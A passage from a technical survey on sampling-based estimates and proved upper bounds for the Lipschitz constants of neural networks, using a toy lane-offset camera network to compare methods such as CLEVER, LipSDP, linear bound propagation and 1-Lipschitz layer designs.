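A statement such as "L is at most 0.216 with 97.5 per cent probability" omits the assumption that the model of the maxima is correct. The 97.5 per cent is the probability that the margin is large enough under that assumption. Nobody has estimated the probability that the model is correct, and for a camera network, whether it is correct is the larger uncertainty.

### What N samples establish on their own

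There is a weaker statement that needs no fitted curve. Draw N inputs independently from some distribution over the region and note the largest slope. Then the share of the region with a steeper slope exceeds η with probability at most

(1 − η)ᴺ

where the same distribution that supplied the samples also measures the share. To see why, consider the steepest inputs that together make up a share η of the region. The share beyond the observed maximum can exceed η only if every sample missed this group. One sample misses it with probability 1 − η, and N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − η)ᴺ. If several inputs tie at the edge of the group, the group is larger than η and the probability of missing it is smaller still.

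For η = 1 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, N has to be at least ln 0.01/ln 0.99, which rounds up to 459. For η = 0.1 per cent at the same confidence, N has to be at least 4,603. These numbers don't depend on whether the input is one brightness value or three million pixel values, on the network's architecture, or on how its slopes are distributed.

The brightness network breaks its tolerance even when this statement is true. Its steep strip makes up exactly 1 per cent of the range. If all 459 samples miss the strip, the largest observed slope is 1, and 1 per cent of the range has a steeper slope, which the statement allows. If any sample hits the strip, the largest observed slope is 51 and no part of the range is steeper, so the statement is again true. The requirement can also fail for brightness values just outside the strip, because a permitted change can carry them across it. In total,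 it fails for nearly 5 per cent of brightness values, although only 1 per cent have a steep slope.

For pairs of inputs, Malherbe and Vayatis prove a similar result. They round the steepest observed slope up to the next value on a fixed list of candidates. With t random inputs, the rounded value is a valid Lipschitz bound with probability at least

1 − (1 − Γ)^⌊t/2⌋

where Γ is the probability that a random pair has a slope above the candidate just below the correct one. The exponent is t/2, rounded down, because t inputs make only that many pairs with no input in common. Suppose that the list for the brightness network contains 26 and 52. A random pair has a slope above 26 with probability 0.0004, so the formula requires about 23,000 inputs for 99 per cent confidence that the answer is at least 52.

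An engineer cannot use this as a confidence level for an upper bound, because calculating Γ requires knowing the correct candidate, which is unknown. If the strip were ten times narrower and the jump just as large, random samples would look much the same, but Γ for the correct candidate would be far smaller. Keslin (2026) points out in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the constant without sampling every input, because the constant is a supremum over all of them. Despite its title, the paper constructs a *lower* confidence bound, for simulations with random noise. This bound approaches the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows. A reviewer who finds "upper confidence bound" in a test report should therefore ask whether the bound is upper or lower.

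### How the assumptions fail

The formula (1 − η)ᴺ assumes only that the draws are independent and come from the distribution used to measure the share η. Test data can easily violate these assumptions. At 30 frames per second, 459 consecutive frames cover about 15 seconds on one road, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they carry far less information than 459 independent draws. Even if the frames were independent, the recordings might not represent conditions on the road.

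Estimators that use gradients also need the function to be continuous, and in practice the gradients must reflect how steeply it changes. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample that puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile classifier, rounding every pixel value to one of a fixed number of levels. With 255 steps, the pictures hardly change and the classifier is about as fragile as before. But a staircase is flat at almost every point, so every sampled gradient is zero. The fitted constant is then also zero, and CLEVER returns the largest radius it can.

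CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase is not one, so Goodfellow makes it Lipschitz by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. The ramps must be narrow enough that random samples are unlikely to land on them. This is harder for large images, because a single pixel value on a ramp produces a non-zero gradient. With three million values per image and 512,000 samples, the ramps would have to take up less than about one part in a trillion of each step. At that width, a ramp is indistinguishable from a jump in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so for images the counterexample is in effect the original staircase.

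The staircase is contrived, but similar functions occur in practice. A camera pipeline that rounds to 8 bits is a staircase if the engineers count it as part of the network. Goodfellow also points to sigmoid units, S-shaped functions that flatten out at both ends. If a unit's input is large enough, the computer rounds its slope to exactly zero. An engineer who knows about such a step can remove it before sampling, and Goodfellow accepts that the estimates may then be reasonable. He objects that a good CLEVER score can come from either a stable network or a missing gradient, and engineers can't tell which from the score.

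Extreme value estimators also assume that the upper tail of the slopes has the fitted form all the way to the endpoint. Suppose the slopes are spread evenly between 0 and 10, as before, except in one billionth of the region, where the slope is 1,000. CLEVER's 512,000 samples would include a point from that part about once in 2,000 attempts. The rest of the time, the maxima follow the reverse Weibull curve almost perfectly, the fit passes its test, and the estimate is about 10.

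For ReLU networks, the assumption fails even in principle. Weng and colleagues prove in an appendix that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. The same holds for deeper ReLU networks, which also consist of finitely many linear pieces. As batches grow, their maxima concentrate at the largest value and never approach a reverse Weibull curve. In the brightness network, the maximum of a batch of ten is 51 with probability about 0.10 and 1 otherwise. In a batch of 1,024, it is almost always 51. Large networks have so many pieces that their slopes look continuous, which is probably why the fits in the CLEVER experiments passed.

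Finally, the estimate needs enough samples near the steepest point, which becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a network computes the mean of all three million values in a colour image and passes it to the brightness network. A frame has a mean of 0.59, and each value may change by up to 0.02, so the region contains the image in which every value is 0.02 higher and the mean is 0.61. The offset jumps by 0.52 m between these two images.

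A uniform random draw from the region changes each value independently. Some go up and others go down, so the mean typically moves by less than 0.00001. To reach the strip at 0.60, it would have to move by about 1,500 standard deviations. Every sampled gradient will therefore give a slope of 1, even after a trillion draws. The statement about shares remains true, since the steep images make up a vanishingly small share of the region, but a disturbance as simple as slightly brightening the picture breaks the tolerance.

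Sampling uniformly from a Euclidean ball has a related problem, because in high dimensions almost all the samples fall near the edge. In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a small colour photograph, fewer than one sample in ten trillion falls within 99 per cent of the radius. CLEVER's samples for such photographs therefore lie at a distance of almost exactly 5 from the original, although the attacks in the table changed labels at distances of around 0.2. Choosing a smaller R brings the samples closer to the original, but almost all of them still fall near the edge of the smaller ball.

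The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For twice-differentiable functions, *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2019) gives a worst case in which the number of samples needed to estimate the constant to within a small relative error δ grows like (1/δ)^(2d − 1) for d inputs. With δ at 10 per cent, each extra input multiplies that term by 100. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei, 2025) describes the same exponential growth in existing methods that certify the stability of unknown dynamical systems from samples. Its own method gives a guarantee with certainty if the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is already known, which is little help to an engineer who is sampling to find the constant.

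### Searching for steep points

Nearly all random draws change the input in directions that barely affect the output. An engineer can instead use the gradient to choose the next input. For the network that averages three million values, the gradient shows that the offset rises when any value rises. Raising all of them by 0.02 brings the mean to 0.61 and exposes the jump of 0.52 m in one step, whereas random sampling would almost never find it.

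Searching also helps with a single input. Suppose the engineer picks 100 random brightness values and checks the offset 0.02 above and below each. Since the offset always rises with brightness, these two checks find the largest change within that distance. The search succeeds from any starting value between about 0.582 and 0.628, so the probability that all 100 attempts fail is below 1 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for 100 sampled gradients.

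Every change that a search finds proves a lower bound on the constant. For the brightness network, the inputs 0.59 and 0.61 give a bound of 0.52/0.02, or 26. If a classifier labels a traffic light "red" with a margin of 1.4 and an attack changes the label to "amber" at a distance of 0.5, the red score minus the amber score has a constant of at least 1.4/0.5, or 2.8. Unlike a fitted endpoint, these bounds need no assumption about tails, and anyone can check them by running the network on the two inputs.

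For a ReLU network, searching for large changes in the output is better than searching for large gradients. The gradient is constant on each linear piece, so it doesn't show which direction leads to a steeper piece. Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022) had this problem in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms* when they tried to train networks to a chosen constant. Their method moves towards steeper points, which requires second derivatives, so they had to replace ReLU with a smoother function.

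No search gives an upper bound on the constant. Malherbe and Vayatis prove this for the general task of finding the maximum of a Lipschitz function. For any search method, number of evaluations, and size of error, there is a function whose maximum the method will almost certainly miss by more than that error. If that function's Lipschitz constant is known, the worst-case error shrinks, but only in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n evaluations and d inputs, so halving the error with 20 inputs takes about a million times as many evaluations.

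They also prove that a method succeeds on every Lipschitz function in the long run only if its evaluations eventually cover the whole input space. A search that concentrates on promising places is faster but loses that guarantee. It is still a good way to find faults, because real networks are not designed to defeat it. But when the search fails, the network may be stable, the search may have started in the wrong places, or something like Goodfellow's staircase may have hidden the gradients.

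A manufacturer can still use the lower bound alongside a proved upper bound. For the brightness network, the search gives a lower bound of 26 and the sum of the terms' constants gives an upper bound of 101, so the true constant lies between them. If the requirement is a constant of at most 5, the search shows that the network fails, and there is no reason to spend money on a tighter proof. If the requirement is at most 60, the two bounds don't show whether the network meets it.

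### Tests against a known constant

Researchers usually compare estimators with one another, which does not show how far any estimate is from the true constant. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their estimator on five functions of one variable whose constants they knew. They collect the slopes between pairs of samples, replace each slope with a small smooth bump, and add the bumps to form a curve. Their estimate is the largest slope at which the curve is above a small threshold. With 100 samples, it averaged 3.36 for a function whose constant is 3.14, and 8.97 for one whose constant is 8.38. Every estimate was above the true value, and the estimates were closer with 500 samples.

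Those results are good, but they come from functions with a single input. The estimates are high because the bumps extend past the steepest observed slope, by an amount that depends on their width. Chakrabarty and colleagues regard overestimates as an advantage, since a controller designed for too large a constant is still safe for the true one. But the bumps contain no information about steep places that the samples missed, so the estimate could be too low for a network with thousands of inputs.

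Piat and colleagues constructed ReLU networks of various sizes with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. They chose the weights so that no layer can lengthen its input, which means the constant is at most 1. They also aligned the layers so that an input in one particular direction keeps its length through all of them. For such an input, the values entering each ReLU are never negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The constant is therefore also at least 1.

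The study compared four methods for estimating the Lipschitz constant. One sampled points at random and took the steepest slope. Its accuracy fell as the number of network inputs grew, unless the number of samples grew too, but did not depend on the number of layers. Two others used SeqLip, the heuristic from Scaman and Virmaux, with different optimizers. The genetic optimizer brought SeqLip's accuracy close to 1, while the greedy one rarely found the correct value. The fourth was LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, which gives a proved upper bound.

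These networks are easy cases because the steepest direction can be read off from the first layer's weights, and Piat and colleagues warn that good results on them would give too favourable a picture. Failure is more informative, since a method that cannot find the constant here is unlikely to find it in a camera network. Piat and colleagues did not include CLEVER or any other extreme value estimator, so the test does not show how accurately a fitted endpoint estimates a known constant. Random sampling still ran on larger networks where the other methods could not. LipSDP was very accurate but finished only on small networks.

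## Proving an upper bound for a trained network

No sample, however large, gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so a manufacturer must derive one from the network's weights. All the methods replace the network with a simpler description that allows everything the real network can do, and usually some things it cannot. A bound for the simpler description also holds for the network, so the methods are sound. The bound gets looser as the description allows more behaviour that the network cannot produce. The methods below are ordered roughly by how much computation they need.

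### Multiplying the layer norms

If one layer stretches a change in its input by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the two together stretch it by at most 12. The norm product bounds the whole network in the same way, by multiplying the norms of all the weight matrices. ReLUs never lengthen a change, so they don't increase the bound. The method takes a fraction of a second and works on networks of any size.

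In the brightness network, the first layer copies x to three neurons, so its matrix is a column of three ones with norm √3. The output layer has weights 1, 50 and −50, so its norm is √5001. The product of the two norms is about 122, while the true constant is 51. The product is too high because the output layer responds most strongly when its second input rises and its third falls, but the first layer always moves all three neurons in the same direction.

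The product of the layer norms also depends on how the weights are scaled. An engineer can multiply the incoming weights and thresholds of the last two neurons by √50 and divide their outgoing weights by √50. The network still computes the same function, but both layers now have norm √101 and the product falls to 101.

The norm product leaves out the biases, so it can't reflect where neurons switch on. It is still 122 for brightness values from 0.78 to 0.82, where the slope is 1. In a deep network, the excess in each layer multiplies. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a norm product of 365 million for a six-layer classifier of small photographs.

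### Bounding the Jacobian over a region

A tighter bound requires the biases and an input region as well as the weights. The method first computes the range of values that can enter each neuron for inputs in the region. The neuron's slope is 1 if this range is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. If the range includes zero, the method allows any slope from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the slopes and weights together, layer by layer, to get a range for every entry of the Jacobian. The bound is the largest norm that these ranges permit.

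For the brightness network over [0, 1], the first neuron is always on and the other two may be on or off. The slope is therefore

1 + 50·s₂ − 50·s₃, with s₂ and s₃ each between 0 and 1

which lies between −49 and 51. The bound is 51, the exact constant, but this is partly luck. A slope of 51 requires the second neuron to be on and the third off, which happens inside the strip. A slope of −49 requires the reverse, which never happens. The method treats the two neurons as independent, although they always switch in the same order. If the third neuron's threshold were also 0.60, the two large terms would cancel everywhere and the network would simply return x. The interval bound would still be 51.

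Over [0.78, 0.82], all three neurons are on, so the slope is exactly 1 + 50 − 50 = 1. If a frame has a brightness of 0.80 and the perturbation radius is 0.02, the offset provably moves by at most 0.02 m.

Smaller regions help because fewer neurons can switch inside them. For a radius of 0.02, even the exact global constant allows a shift of 51·0.02 = 1.02 m, ten times the tolerance, so it cannot prove that any frame meets the requirement. If an engineer computes a separate bound for the region around each frame, the interval method gives 1 for every brightness below 0.58 or above 0.63, which proves the requirement for 95 per cent of the range. The requirement fails between about 0.582 and 0.628, and only about 0.3 per cent of the range meets it without a proof.

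In deeper networks, the intervals widen from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues reduce this widening by replacing constant limits with straight lines. Suppose J, the part of the Jacobian that reaches a neuron from the output side, is known to lie between −1.5 and 1.5, and the neuron's slope is anywhere from 0 to 1. Their product then lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and an interval method keeps only those two limits. Linear bound propagation keeps an upper and a lower line that depend on J. At J = 0.5, the lines give limits of −0.5 and 1.0, a range half as wide as the interval, while the true range is 0 to 0.5.

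The lines also preserve the product's dependence on J, so later steps can cancel terms that depend on the same quantity. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines is tighter for this step. They also show that an earlier method, RecurJac, is the special case that uses intervals where the sign of J is uncertain.

The method suits the maximum norm because it bounds each neuron separately. Shi and colleagues warn that its bounds may be much looser in the Euclidean norm. A manufacturer worried about strong changes in a small part of the image would therefore turn to the next family of methods, which work directly in the Euclidean norm.

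### Semidefinite programming

The LipSDP method of Fazlyab and colleagues starts from a property shared by ReLU and most other activation functions, which is that their slope always lies between 0 and 1. If the value entering a neuron changes by a, the value leaving it changes by some b between 0 and a, so

b·(a − b) ≥ 0

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative number λ. It then looks for the smallest ρ for which some choice of these multipliers satisfies

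‖change in output‖² + 2·Σ λᵢ·bᵢ·(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ ρ·‖change in input‖²

for every change in the input and all values of the bᵢ. In the real network the sum is never negative, so dropping it leaves a valid bound of √ρ. Finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices that standard solvers can handle.

For the brightness network, the multipliers 51, 2,550 and 2,550 give ρ = 2,601, which is 51². A reviewer can check this without repeating the search by confirming that one 4 × 4 matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The bound is exact here because LipSDP analyzes both layers together and accounts for their directions.

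Fazlyab and colleagues propose three variants of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron, used above, has one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer, which makes it faster but gives a looser bound, about 62 for the brightness network. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of neurons and is meant to be the most accurate, but it is not sound.

LipSDP-Network assumes that if the inputs of two neurons change by amounts that differ by d, their outputs change by amounts that differ by between zero and d. This can be false for ReLUs. If one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −2 to −1, both inputs rise by 1, but the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0. In the brightness network, the inputs of the three neurons always change equally, so the assumption implies that their outputs do too. The two large terms then cancel, and LipSDP-Network can return a supposed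 bound arbitrarily close to 1, although the true constant is 51. A manufacturer should therefore ask which variant produced a LipSDP figure, and accept it as proof only if it came from one of the other two variants.

LipSDP is a global method. It allows every neuron any slope from 0 to 1, whatever the region, so it also gives 51 on [0.78, 0.82]. It slows down as networks grow. For a single hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000, about 140 times as long for six times as many neurons.

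Fazlyab and colleagues handle larger networks by splitting them into pieces, bounding each piece and multiplying the bounds. This took about 12 minutes for a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each. But multiplying the bounds also multiplies their errors, as in the norm product. With five layers in each piece, that network has 100 pieces, and if each bound were 10 per cent too high, the product would be nearly 14,000 times too high.

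### One layer at a time

ECLipsE-Gen-Local, from Xu and Sivaranjani, replaces the large semidefinite program with a small one for each layer. It also uses the region, a Euclidean ball, to narrow the range of slopes. For each layer, it does the following:

1. Use the results from earlier layers to bound how far each neuron's input can move per unit change in the network's input.
2. Multiply that bound by the radius of the region, which gives a range around the neuron's value at the centre.
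3. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation function over that range.
4. Choose the multipliers for the layer and pass on a matrix that summarizes all the layers so far.

In the brightness network with a centre of 0.80 and a radius of 0.02, the values entering the three neurons are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.19, and each can vary by at most 0.02. All three stay positive across that range, so every neuron's slope is exactly 1. The method then merges the two layers into one with a slope of 1.

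Xu and Sivaranjani prove soundness by induction. The bounds for the first layer depend only on its weights, so they are valid. Valid bounds for one layer give valid ranges, which give valid slopes, which give valid bounds for the next layer. Poorly chosen multipliers can make the resulting bound looser but not invalid.

The method has three versions. Acc chooses a multiplier for each neuron, Fast chooses one for each layer, and CF uses a formula instead of optimization. On a random network with 70 layers of 120 neurons, Acc gave a bound of 4,764 in 24 minutes, Fast gave 52,767 in 6 minutes, and CF gave 28 million in 3.4 seconds. The norm product gave a bound of 8 × 10¹⁴.

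The method's weakness is that it fixes each layer's multipliers before it reaches most of the later layers. Xu and Sivaranjani tested 20 smaller random networks with 5 to 25 layers. In 11 of them, Acc gave a looser bound than LipSDP-Neuron, although only Acc used the region. Both bounds are proved, so an engineer who can run both methods can use the smaller bound.

The choice of region also affects the certified radius. For one digit image and a conventionally trained network, the Fast version gave these bounds:

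| Radius of the region | Proved bound | Radius supported by a lead of 1.4 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 0.0126 | 0.0126 |
| 1/32 | 58.1 | 0.0170 | 0.0170 |
| 1/64 | 44.6 | 0.0222 | 0.0156 |
| 1/256 | 16.3 | 0.0606 | 0.0039 |

The third column applies the formula M/(√2·L) to the lead of 1.4 from the traffic light example. The certified radius can't exceed the radius of the region, so the smallest region gives the smallest certified radius even though it has the lowest Lipschitz bound. Xu and Sivaranjani try several region radii and keep the best result. On a network trained for robustness, this gave certified radii on average 6.14 times as large as those from the norm product.

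### Exact search

An exact method must determine which combinations of neuron states can occur in the region. If k neurons can be on or off, there may be up to 2ᵏ combinations. Branch and bound avoids checking them all. It splits the problem into two parts, one where a neuron whose state is uncertain is on and one where it is off, and computes an upper bound on the slope in each. It discards any part whose bound is below a slope already found elsewhere.

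In the brightness network, the second and third neurons are uncertain over [0, 1], which gives four combinations. The slope is 1 when both are off or both are on, and 51 when only the second is on. It would be −49 with only the third on, but an exact method discards that combination because no brightness is both above 0.61 and below 0.60. If both thresholds were 0.60, the exact method would discard both combinations with only one neuron on and return the correct answer of 1, whereas the interval method would return 51.

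LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's method, uses a mixed-integer programming solver, with a binary variable for each uncertain neuron. LipBaB combines interval bounds with its own branch and bound. Either can stop early and report the largest bound among the remaining parts, which is a valid upper bound but can be very loose. On a network with eight layers of 32 neurons, LipMIP's bound after 1,000 seconds was 18,938, about 100 times the norm product.

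Shi and colleagues add splitting to linear bound propagation. When they split one neuron, they leave the ranges of the others unchanged, so the calculation can still include impossible combinations of ranges and the bound may not be exact. For a digit classifier with 20 neurons in each hidden layer, a minute of splitting lowered the average bound from 688 to 397. For a convolutional classifier with about 9,000 hidden neurons, it lowered the bound by only 0.3 per cent, because the larger network has far too many uncertain neurons for a minute of splitting to make much difference.

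### Published comparisons

Shi and colleagues ran most of these methods on a small classifier with 16 inputs and 64 neurons in each hidden layer, trained on artificial data. The table shows the bounds and running times for regions of four sizes, in the maximum norm.

| Method | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 33.0 (0.01 s) | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
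| LipSDP, converted from the Euclidean norm | 27.3 (93 s) | 27.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| RecurJac | 15.5 (19 s) | 16.2 (18 s) | 20.3 (17 s) | 65.3 (18 s) |
| Linear bound propagation | 15.5 (4 s) | 16.0 (5 s) | 17.5 (6 s) | 40.3 (6 s) |
| Linear bound propagation with splitting | 15.5 (5 s) | 15.8 (14 s) | 16.3 (14 s) | 32.7 (60 s) |
| LipBaB | 15.5 (3 s) | 17.1 (60 s) | 30.6 (63 s) | 56.0 (60 s) |
| LipMIP | 15.5 (8 s) | 15.7 (404 s) | 102.6 (stopped at 1,000 s) | 244.5 (stopped at 1,000 s) |

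In the smallest region, every local method finds the exact Lipschitz constant. At a radius of 0.05, linear bound propagation with splitting gives a bound within 1 per cent of the exact constant and takes a thirtieth of LipMIP's time. At 0.2, all the local methods give looser bounds than LipSDP, which covers the whole input space, and most give looser bounds than the norm product. The true constant is at most 27.3 in all of these regions, so any bound above that is loose.

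Fewer methods are available for larger networks. The first three rows of the next table come from Shi and colleagues, and the last comes from Xu and Sivaranjani.

| Network and data | Region | Norm product | Alternative method | Tightest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutional layers, about 9,000 hidden neurons, digits | Maximum-norm ball around a test image | 80,240 | RecurJac: 12,515 (115 s) | Linear bound propagation with splitting: 5,459 (60 s) |
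| 4 convolutional layers, about 94,000 hidden neurons, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | As above | 365 million | RecurJac: 12.5 million | Linear bound propagation: 1.05 million (30 s) |
| 4 convolutional layers with 32 filters each, larger photographs (TinyImageNet) | As above | 87 million | RecurJac: 714,000 | Linear bound propagation: 25,100 (137 s) |
| 70 layers of 120 neurons, random weights, 5 inputs | Euclidean ball of radius 1 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | LipSDP-Neuron, in pieces of 10 layers: 32,300 (27 min) | ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Acc: 4,764 (24 min) |

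The figures for images are averages over 100 test images. On the larger photographs, linear bound propagation gives a bound about 3,500 times lower than the norm product, but still too high to be of much use. If the top score leads the second by 10, a bound of 25,100 certifies a radius of 10/(2·25,100), or about 0.0002. That is a twentieth of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The lane-offset network needs a bound of 25.5 m per unit to tolerate one grey level, although class scores aren't measured in metres, so the comparison is only rough.

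The largest networks reported in these papers vary greatly in size by method. LipMIP finished on the classifier with 64 neurons per hidden layer, for a radius of up to 0.05. LipSDP-Neuron handled 3,000 hidden neurons without splitting the network, and 50,000 by splitting it into 100 pieces. ECLipsE-Gen-Local reached 70 layers of 120 neurons, or about 8,000 neurons, and linear bound propagation reached about 94,000. The norm product is the only method with no practical limit on network size.

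Perception networks are much larger. The first layer of YOLOv3, the detector that Chiang and colleagues smoothed, has 32 filters. For a 416 × 416 pixel image, that layer alone has 5.5 million neurons, nearly 60 times as many as the whole CIFAR-10 network in the table. The matrix in LipSDP has a row and a column for every input and every hidden neuron, so storing it in full for a one-megapixel colour image would take 9 trillion entries for the inputs alone. Shi and colleagues state that their method still has difficulty with residual networks that have tens of convolutional layers.

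Running time also limits how many regions a manufacturer can cover. At 30 seconds per image, the calculation for the CIFAR-10 network would take about 83 hours on one graphics card to cover 10,000 frames. For a perception network, it would take far longer per frame and might not finish.

### Convolution and attention

LipSDP and ECLipsE-Gen-Local apply to fully connected networks, in which each layer is a matrix followed by activation functions. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that a convolutional layer can be rewritten in this form, but the matrix is very large. The first layer of the digit network above has 8 filters of 4 × 4 weights, or 128 weights. As a matrix from 784 inputs to 5,000 neurons, it has 3.9 million entries, nearly all zero. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. Linear bound propagation can handle convolutions without writing out the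 matrix, which is largely why it works on larger image networks.

Many newer perception networks are transformers, which use attention layers. An attention layer receives a list of vectors called tokens, typically one per image patch, and replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. In dot-product attention, the weight that token x gives to token y is proportional to exp(x·y). The layer therefore multiplies parts of its input together, so it does not fit LipSDP's model of a neuron as a single number passing through an activation function.

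Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Take three tokens that are single numbers, a, c and −c. The new value of the first token is

(a·exp(a²) + c·exp(ac) − c·exp(−ac)) / (exp(a²) + exp(ac) + exp(−ac))

At a = 0, all three weights are equal and the slope with respect to a is (1 + 2c²)/3. This is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. The slope grows without limit as c increases, because a small change in a shifts the weight between two tokens that are farther apart.

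If the tokens stay within a bounded region, so does the slope. Suppose no token is longer than R. Let V be the matrix that the layer applies to the averaged tokens, and A the matrix it uses to compare them, including any scaling. If no input token moves by more than a distance D, then no output token moves by more than

‖V‖·(1 + 2·‖A‖·R²)·D

The 1 accounts for the movement of the tokens being averaged. The weights also change, both when the token being compared moves and when the tokens it is compared with move. Each of these two effects adds at most ‖A‖·R², because the tokens' spread in any direction is at most R. In the three-token example, the formula gives 1 + 2c², three times the slope above.

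This bound limits how far any one token can move. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of tokens gives a bound on the combined Euclidean length of all the movements. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 patches has 4,096 tokens, so the factor is 64.

Most transformers normalize each token before the attention layer, which limits R for every image. A transformer can then have a finite global constant, but normalization divides by the spread of the token's entries, so it can greatly amplify small changes when the entries are nearly equal. Software usually adds 0.00001 to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the amplification to a factor of about 316. For tokens of 768 numbers, weight matrices of norm 1 and the usual division of dot products by 8, the attention formula gives 193. Multiplying the two factors gives a bound of about 61,000 for one layer, and multiplying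 over twelve layers gives more than 10⁵⁷.

A transformer therefore has a usable bound only on a region where the tokens are neither too long nor too uniform at any layer. Pixel values are bounded, so such limits exist in principle, but a tool has to prove them layer by layer. The ranges it proves widen with depth, as they do in a ReLU network. Shi and colleagues describe their framework as applicable to general architectures, but their experiments cover only fully connected and convolutional networks.

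### Comparing the proof with a sample

A proved upper bound may be high because the network's true Lipschitz constant is high or because the proof is loose. A lower bound from a sample or a search helps to show which is the case. If the upper bound is 20 per cent above the lower bound, it is at most 20 per cent above the true constant.

The earlier lower bound of 26 and upper bound of 101 could not show whether the brightness network met a requirement that its Lipschitz constant be at most 60. The interval method gives an upper bound of 51, so the network meets the requirement. A gradient sampled inside the strip is also 51, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly 51.

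Xu and Sivaranjani made this comparison for a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. Their lower bound, the gradient norm at the centre of the region, is 0.00154. The norm product is 3 × 10¹⁰.

| Radius of the region | Proved bound (Acc) | Proved bound divided by lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 938,000 | 610 million |
| 1/5 | 84,700 | 55 million |
| 1/25 | 0.00903 | 5.9 |
| 1/125 | 0.00211 | 1.4 |
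| 1/625 | 0.00221 | 1.4 |
| 1/3,125 | 0.00154 | 1.0 |

When the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25, the proven limit on how far the output can move from its value at the centre falls from about 17,000 to less than 0.0004. At the smallest radius, the Lipschitz bound is exact to the precision shown. The bound rises slightly between 1/125 and 1/625, although the true constant can't rise when the region shrinks. An engineer can keep the figure for 1/125, which is valid for every smaller region inside that one. The CF version, which takes almost no time to compute, still gave 600,000 at the smallest radius, where the gap between its bound and the true constant is entirely due to the proof method.

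At a radius of 1/5, the ratio of 55 million could come from a loose upper bound, a loose lower bound or both. The lower bound is the gradient at the centre, and the network may be much steeper elsewhere in the ball. A search through the ball could raise the lower bound, and splitting the ball into smaller regions could reduce the upper one. Until one of the bounds improves, a manufacturer can't tell whether to change the network or pay for a better proof.

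The lower bound must also be valid. Fazlyab and colleagues compare LipSDP with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call a lower bound on the constant. This is the slope the network would have if every neuron were on, but there may be no input that turns them all on. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has a constant of 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. LipSDP-Neuron also gives 2 for this network, because it allows every neuron to have a slope of 1 at once and so can never return less than that product. When the two figures agree, LipSDP has returned the lowest bound it can, but the true constant may still be lower. A slope measured between two actual inputs is a valid lower bound.

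## Networks built with a known constant, and errors in computing it

The methods above start from a finished network, and for large networks they usually prove bounds too high to be useful. An engineer can instead choose the Lipschitz constant first and design the network around it. Most designs fix it at 1 and then multiply the output by the factor its units require. Certifying an output then takes a single run of the network. However, the constraint lowers accuracy, and the constant is only as reliable as the software that enforces it.

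### Layers that preserve distance

The norm product is usually too high because successive layers stretch different directions most. This mismatch can't arise if each layer treats all directions alike. An orthogonal matrix W, a square matrix with WᵀW = I, preserves every distance, as Luo and colleagues show in one line:

‖W(x − y)‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖²

Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so a chain of them has a norm product of 1, which is also its true Lipschitz constant. The usual activation functions can't lengthen a change, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1. Adding the outputs of two such branches can double a change, so the designer divides the sum by 2. Placing the outputs side by side can lengthen a change by a factor of √2, so in that case the designer divides by √2.

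ReLU suits these networks poorly because it can leave them less steep than the constraint allows. For example, |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is a two-layer network whose layers each have norm √2. Scaling each layer down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the maximum allowed slope. Designers therefore often prefer activation functions such as the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1.

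Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train orthogonal matrices. An engineer can add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, but this only pulls the weights towards orthogonality, so the trained layer's norm may be slightly above 1. A parameterization avoids this by computing W from unconstrained parameters θ with a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which always gives a rotation in the 2 × 2 case. Manifold optimization instead changes the training step so that each update turns one orthogonal matrix into another.

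The method in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) limits the constant of the whole network during training, instead of limiting each layer separately, with an inequality like that of LipSDP. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of neurons. A faster version returns to one limit per layer and enforces it only on random subspaces, so an engineer would still have to prove a bound for the finished network.

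### One block of LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to two billion parameters by manifold optimization. The input to each block is a grid of positions with C numbers, called channels, at each position. The block does the following:

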